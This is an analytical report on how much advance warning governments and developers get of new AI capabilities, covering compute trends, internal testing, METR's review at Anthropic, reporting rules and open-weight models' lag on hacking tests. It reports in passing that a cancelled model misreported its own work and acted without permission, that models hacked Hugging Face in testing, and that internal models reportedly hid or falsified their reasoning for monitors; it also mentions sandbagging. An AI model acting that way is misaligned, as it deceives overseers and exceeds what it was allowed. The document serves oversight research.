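More computing does not always mean more ability. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, 2025), so ranking models by training compute would have wrongly suggested that GPT-5 was less capable. According to Epoch AI, the amount of new AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over roughly the same period, the time horizons that METR measures began to double faster, so a forecast based on computing capacity would have suggested a slowdown while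 abilities were accelerating.

This is partly because developers now get more out of a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques used at this stage, including letting a model use more computing power while answering. Outsiders can't detect these techniques from satellite images or company accounts.

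### How fast does the same ability get cheaper to train?

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. They often combine it with the size of a training run:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If the computing needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time for a tenfold fall is:

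years = log(10) / log(r)

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that needed 10^26 operations would then need only 10^25, the EU's threshold, after about two years at the slowest rate or less than seven months at the fastest.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), models from 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
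| Anson Ho's later best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 0.83 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.56 years |

The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, where Barnett works. The method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least computing up to each date, and fit a line through them. Repeating this at different levels gives several rates, with a median of 16× per year and a subjectively weighted average of about 60×. The older estimate of 3× covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

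In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews the evidence and estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The published estimates that Ho plots range from about 1.1 to 300. Many are based on only a few models, because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a factor of only about 1.6 when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take almost five years.

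These estimates don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's figures are for matching an existing ability, which can be much easier than reaching it for the first time. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The larger model has to exist first, so fast catch-up doesn't mean that new abilities will arrive equally fast. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models also find very rapid progress.

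Gains from new methods may also depend on the size of the training run. Ho describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for much larger runs, someone training on a small cluster would benefit less from new methods than a frontier developer would.

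Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the EU wants to lower its threshold before anyone can train a similar model with fewer than 10^25. If the amendment takes a year, the net warning is about 13 months if the compute needed falls 3× a year, and about −5 months if it falls 60× a year. At Ho's best guess, the net warning is zero, which is too late because the amendment would take effect just as such training becomes possible. Barnett concludes that governments would also need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

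### Computing at the time of use

The EU threshold counts only training compute, so it gives no warning when someone gets a new ability out of an old model by running it for longer. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results took enough compute, only large clusters could produce them, and governments might already be monitoring those clusters.

This protection weakens as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today will cost $100 in two to three years. Epoch AI estimates a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At the top of that range, the same fall would take eight months.

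While a model is still expensive to use, a government willing to spend $10,000 on a test can see what the model will do for poorer users later. This gives early warning of misuse by petty criminals, who have to wait for the price to fall, but not of misuse by a foreign intelligence agency, which can pay the initial price.

### Which responses fit the notice?

The first public announcement at Abilene and the land clearing at Colossus 2 each gave enough notice to amend a law but not to write a new one. The calculation below uses the EU's recent times of about 12 months for an amendment and 45 months for the first bans in a new law.

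| Notice and endpoint | Months | Net warning, amendment | Net warning, new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, announcement to first operational building | 14 | +2 | −31 |
| Abilene, announcement to GPT-5.5's release | 21 | +9 | −24 |
| Colossus 2, land clearing to a model seven months after the first cluster | 15 | +3 | −30 |

The response also has to be worthwhile whatever the model turns out to do. A government could use the time to hire testers, require stronger security at data centres or give inspectors the right to enter them. A hospital could do much less, because its technicians need to know which systems a model can attack. The input signals are best suited to limits on training itself, where the site matters more than what the model can do, but even for these, two months is little time to decide to propose a law.

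All of this depends on knowing where the chips are. At launch, Epoch AI's public database covered 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Information about most of the rest is harder to piece together, though not secret. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy.

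Deliberate concealment is a bigger problem. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the sales and financial records investigators normally follow, and that governments may hide other chips in military data centres or stockpile them before a ban. A small share of the world's chips could be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. About 20,000 H100-equivalents, running at 30 per cent of top speed, could complete it in 100 days. That is 2 per cent of the capacity at Abilene, and chips as efficient as Abilene's would need about 16 megawatts. Big technology companies spent the past decade building data centres of around 50 megawatts, so the whole run would fit inside one of them.

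A training run that needs 20,000 chips would need only 2,000 after a year of tenfold algorithmic progress. If progress were 60-fold, it would need fewer than 350, and someone watching for the construction of gigawatt-scale data centres would get no warning of it.

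## When do outsiders learn what unreleased models can do?

A developer's staff are the first to learn what a new model can do. They test it during and after training, and often use it for their own programming and research before any customer sees it. Public release is therefore a late signal of ability, and it may come after the last chance to prevent harms that begin inside the company.

### From internal use to release

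Outsiders can rarely date a model's first internal use, but they can sometimes date the first public sign that an unreleased model existed. The developer must have had the model since at least that date, so the time from then until release is the minimum time the developer had it before releasing it.

OpenAI announced test scores for its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a version of it on 16 April 2025. The gap was shorter for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that internal tests had left OpenAI unable to rule out "critical" hacking ability, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September. Outsiders learned of another unreleased OpenAI model through an accident. According to MacRumors (2026), this model, which was not Astra, was one of two that hacked Hugging Face during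 internal testing.

| Model | First public sign | Release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024, test scores | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, test results | 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| Unnamed model in the Hugging Face intrusion | 16 July 2026, disclosure of the intrusion | Perhaps still unreleased on 24 November 2026 | 131 days, if so |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026, cancellation | None | No release |

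The minimum gaps run from about four weeks to about four months, and the real gaps are longer. For example, OpenAI had already finished some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra by 7 August. All four models come from OpenAI, and outsiders heard of them early only because the company chose to talk about them or because something went wrong. The table leaves out models that stayed secret until release, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap.

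A few weeks or months can determine whether a response is on time. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one four months after the closed one's release, and hospitals need five months to repair their software. Counting from the release, the net warning is −1 month. If the developer had told the hospitals privately at the first date in the table, the net warning would have been nearly +3 months with a gap like o3's, but still just below zero with a gap like GPT-6 Astra's.

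Even after a model is released, its developer can do more with it than outsiders can. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies run their own models with vastly more computing power than customers can afford.

### How early-warning tests work

Developers have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they learn what a model can do only when they test it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to be triggered early enough that the model is still short of the dangerous level at the next round of testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins of this kind for all developers, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. It also recommends pairing each risk threshold with a required level of protection, and pausing development or deployment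 if the protection isn't ready.

How large should the margin be? The worst case is a model that scores just under the alert threshold on the day of the test. It improves for a full interval before anyone tests it again, and the developer then needs time to respond. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the highest safe setting is:

alert threshold = danger level / 2^((test interval + response time) / doubling time)

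This is the earlier formula for setting an alarm on METR's trend line, with the wait between tests added. Take a danger level of 167 hours on METR's scale, about one working month, and a developer that needs a month to add safeguards:

| Time between tests | Alert threshold, ability doubles every 7 months | Alert threshold, ability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 137 hours | 114 hours |
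| 3 months | 112 hours | 77 hours |
| 6 months | 84 hours | 43 hours |

A developer that tests often can set its alert close to the dangerous level. At the current pace of AI progress, a developer that tests twice a year has to set the alert at about a quarter of that level, and when it goes off, people inside the company will probably complain that it is a false alarm.

A margin chosen for one rate of progress can be too small when progress speeds up. Suppose a developer tests every three months and sets its alert at 112 hours, which gives enough warning if the doubling time is seven months. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, a model that tests just under the alert will reach the danger level about two months later, a month before the next test.

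One remedy is to schedule tests by effective compute instead of by the calendar. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists the intervals three companies had chosen by September 2025. OpenAI tested after every twofold increase, Anthropic after every fourfold and Google DeepMind after every sixfold.

Converting these into months requires a growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Combined with the older estimate that efficiency triples each year, this gives about 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make the total 50-fold, but his tenfold figure is for matching an existing ability and may be too high for the frontier.

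| Increase that triggers a test | Months at 15-fold growth | Months at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 7.9 | 5.5 |

Tests on this schedule become more frequent as progress speeds up, unlike tests at fixed intervals. But someone has to measure effective compute correctly, including gains made after a model's initial training, which are hard to express as compute. Responding also still takes as many weeks as before, so the part of the margin that covers the response has to grow as progress speeds up.

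The formula also assumes that ability rises smoothly. A new model can jump past the alert level and the danger level at once, much as scores on ARC-AGI-3 passed 50 per cent and 99 per cent on the same day. And no margin helps much if a model hides an ability during a test, which is called sandbagging, because its score is then false.

### A test that stopped a release

Internal testing worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for one harm. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes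 using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

If the harm is damage to ChatGPT users and the response is to withhold the model, the closing date for that response was launch day. Cancelling a launch takes little time, so the test was a leading signal for OpenAI. Outsiders had no comparable warning, but they didn't need any for this harm.

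The test did less to prevent harm inside OpenAI, because the model already existed by the time staff had results, and cancelling a launch does not by itself stop people from using a model internally. This is also only one case. Outsiders don't know how many models with similar faults passed their tests, and an official would need that number to work out how often such tests miss faults.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

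Outsiders have had one unusually close look at unreleased models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

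METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index. Scores on that version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

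Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give acceleration estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The second explanation would make the wider comparison less informative. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the published figures alone are weaker evidence than the headline suggests.

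METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to work that needs judgement.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence it could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

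Anthropic had given a similar reason before. When it released Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to selected companies, it credited the model's gains to human researchers rather than AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that the most direct evidence for this was also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". The reason is plausible, since describing a new training method would help competitors. But the public then gets the conclusion and may never get the evidence. The conclusion alone is enough for a government to bring forward a review, but it is hardly a basis for deciding where a legal threshold should be.

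Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That reading no longer fits once the chart includes Anthropic's internal models. An official who waited for releases would have seen the change in pace later.

### How much faster are the researchers?

METR's figure is for the pace of AI progress, and individual researchers must be sped up by more than that. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

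Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. AI mainly speeds up the search for better methods, so methods have to advance more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. If each source had contributed half of the old pace, methods would have to advance three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two are equally important:

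pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing, labour has to increase by the square of the change in pace, so doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner when they work faster, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

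Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12-fold. This agreement is not strong evidence, because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Cotra's calculation is more useful for interpreting such claims, because it shows that even when staff correctly say they work three times as fast, their company's overall rate of progress may not have doubled.

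### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. One way to meet it is with a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's statements about the threshold changed within a few months:

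| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended prospectus adds that this has already happened, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of about twice the earlier pace |
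| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on the behaviour of the models it already had.

Including expectations is sensible because by the time a benchmark trend shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is finished and it is too late to govern that research. A forecast can come early enough, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

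The August report shows that wording can matter a lot when an estimate is near a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

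METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. If they had, the public did not learn of METR's doubt until 113 days later, or of Anthropic's own decision until five days after that.

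Whether November was early enough depends on the closing date. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If a government needs a year to amend a law to restrict automated research, the net warning from 10 November is about +2 months for a closing date at the end of 2027, and about −4 months for one in the middle of the year. Publishing the private doubts in August would have added roughly three months to both figures, removing most of the shortfall in the second case. Todd extrapolated from one company's data, so either date could be wrong by more than three months.

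In the meantime, the main response is Anthropic's own. Its policy sets out plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and systematically assess its models' alignment. These plans can start sooner than a law. Anthropic also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Warnings from staff

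Employees can also warn outsiders directly. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

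Some internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Developers have relied on written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, so this would weaken early-warning tests just as they became more important.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

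The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the staff. The account also gives no test scores or dates for the models, so an official could not use it to identify which systems need protection. Other evidence supports parts of the account. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is fairly good evidence that internal models are ahead of public ones.

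Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, releases would no longer show outsiders, even belatedly, what the companies' best models can do.

### What developers must report

A few legal duties apply to unreleased models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use as well as releases. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. An ability that appears just after one summary could therefore go unreported for three months. At the current pace estimated by METR, time horizons grow by almost 80 per cent in that time.

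A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much in about five minutes, at the revenue they had reached by July. It is also legally unclear what counts as a violation, partly because the frameworks are vague. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Many developers promise only that they "may consider" a pause, which is a hard commitment to break.

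In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Act's duty to report large training runs can also apply before release, though not to the research models it excludes.

The United States briefly required earlier notice. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from 2023, required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the order, officials would have learned that a large model was coming before it existed, but not what it could do, because the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities.

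Anthropic's November disclosures reached the public because the company was preparing to sell shares publicly and had to describe its important risks to investors. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an official who follows only safety publications could have missed it.

### Proposals for earlier reporting

Hastings-Woodhouse designed reporting rules for an imagined government-run AI project, but most of them would also suit private companies. Technical teams would report (1) at regular intervals, such as every quarter, (2) after every set increase in effective compute, and (3) whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Using all three makes a sudden jump less likely to fall between reports. The level that triggers a report would be well below the level that triggers a pause. This applies the logic of DeepMind's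 alert thresholds to informing other people.

The rules also include an emergency channel, modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent threats. In the 1959 channel's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster transmission would not have helped much in the Anthropic case, where analysis and decisions about what to publish caused delays of weeks or months. A more relevant proposal is a protected channel for dissenting staff, with a duty to resolve what they raise. The employees who spoke to Axios could have used it to give officials the technical details that they could not give a journalist.

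Reports about single models may still miss a gradual handover of research to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of this shift. Some track how far automation has gone, such as how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. Others track oversight, including how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do and how often they subvert their instructions.

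The oversight measures cover a danger that METR's estimate of pace leaves out. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight people achieve. Faster research produces more code and experiments to check, while a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people to check them. The gap could therefore grow even if progress did not accelerate. It could also shrink, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help people review them.

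Several of these measures could change before benchmark scores do. A company has to give AI systems permission to start experiments before those experiments can produce a better model, so a change in the permission list might come months before the model's release. Nobody has yet measured how far ahead it comes. Each measure is also ambiguous by itself. Capital's share of spending, for instance, could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together, and would be especially concerned if AI made more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

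They suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry, because the figures are commercially sensitive. Companies would probably accept totals more readily, but totals could hide the most important case, in which a single company speeds up sharply. If one of five equally large developers doubled its pace and the others did not change, the industry average would rise by only 20 per cent. A regulator looking for the first company to automate its research would need separate figures for each company.

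## After a public release, how soon can anyone run the same abilities?

A closed model's release can give useful warning of misuse, because its developer controls access to a new ability only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The time between the two releases, called the open-weight lag, is how long defenders have to prepare.

### How the UK measured the lag

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with earlier closed models. For each open-weight model, the testers looked for the closed model that did about as well, then counted the months between the two releases.

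The first comparison used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and working out how a program operates without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

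GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February. This four-month lag held at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert level had only eight tasks. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

The second comparison used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

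These two results give AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

The headline describes the best open-weight model, not a typical one. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new, so V4-Pro lags by more than seven months on long attacks. The best model is the right one to use for estimating warning time, since attackers can choose which model to download.

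AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. When a model stalls on a range, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a model could do to a real company.

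### Will the next jump take as long to match?

AISI warns that its result is "not predictive" of how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The result gives the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched, but a defender wants to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. The two figures are equal only if the lag stays constant.

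The first evidence came within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But it never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

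Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models behind the April jump. They conclude that openly available models with similar exploit-building ability "have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had planned to publish the weights in late August, so the lag on this skill was between four and five months.

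On broader tests, GLM-5.3 was further behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combines several hacking benchmarks and puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those models predate Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

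Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous. Their comparison is still plausible because it fits AISI's results. Open-weight models seem to match closed ones sooner on single skills than on long attacks. A bank worried about criminals who already know how to run an attack and only need an exploit should therefore use the shorter lag.

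### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far open models lag closed models in general ability range from three to ten months. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its combined index of benchmarks to estimate an average lag of three months. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the analysis for models released since January and estimated four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

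American government testers measured longer lags. CAISI (2026) found that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model equal to GPT-5.2 in overall ability, and GPT-5.2 came out six months earlier.

A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models recently trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The analysis used a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

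| Estimate | Models | Subject of the tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading open models | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro | General | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
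| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | First open model past each threshold | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | First open model past each threshold | General, private tests | 8–10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking, so open-weight models don't consistently catch up fastest in the most dangerous subject. However, Epoch AI's two figures also cover different models, released months apart.

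Whether the test is secret explains more of the difference. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent on that test, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent. On public graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were practically tied at about 91 per cent.

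The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train on public questions or very similar material. Saturation probably contributes too. Nearly every model in CAISI's comparison scored above 90 per cent on the science and mathematics questions, and when every model does well on a test, the lag looks short even if no developer trained on the questions. Private tests can make the lag look too long, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

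The longer lags on private tests are probably the better guide to the risk of job losses, because real work rarely resembles a public benchmark. Direct measurements of hacking are more useful for judging hacking risk than any general index.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

The lag between a model's public release and when anyone can run the same general abilities doesn't seem to be shrinking. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months to four, and the forum analysis found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

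AISI's two ranges suggest that the lag in hacking has shortened, but the evidence is weak and I don't expect it to settle soon. The old range of 6 to 10 months and the new one of 4 to 7 overlap at six to seven months, which is where Barry puts GLM-5.3. The new range also rests on only two models, so a single strong release from Z.ai or Moonshot, or a single strong closed release, can move it by a month or two.

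Defenders can plan before this question is settled. Two governments' tests of hacking have now shown a lag of four months, so a cautious plan should assume four months and not rely on having longer.

### Who can run an open-weight model?

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone who wants to run the same abilities at home would therefore wait up to a year after the closed model's release, instead of about four to seven months for the best open-weight models.

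The extra months offer little protection against criminals, because they can rent computers. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, though this helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

Hosting companies could refuse to serve an attacker, but Epoch AI researchers met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai, when they used GLM-5.3 to attack their own copies of web browsers. They had described the work as a security exercise, and a real attacker could do the same. The lag before the same abilities run on consumer hardware matters more for people who want to leave no record with any company.

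### Do defenders have enough time?

Suppose a hospital depends on ordinary commercial software. When a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out, the software's maker uses it to look for flaws, and finding and fixing them takes an assumed 60 days. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a median of 19 days between a fix and its release in Firefox, and says that large organisations take many weeks or months to install updates. If installation takes 90 days, also an assumption, the whole response takes 169 days.

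The notice date is the closed model's release, and a cautious hospital would take the release of an equally capable open-weight model as the closing date:

| Lag | Source of the lag | Closing minus notice | Response time | Net warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Narrow tasks, 2026 | 122 days | 169 days | −47 days |
| 7 months | Simulated networks, 2026 | 213 days | 169 days | +44 days |
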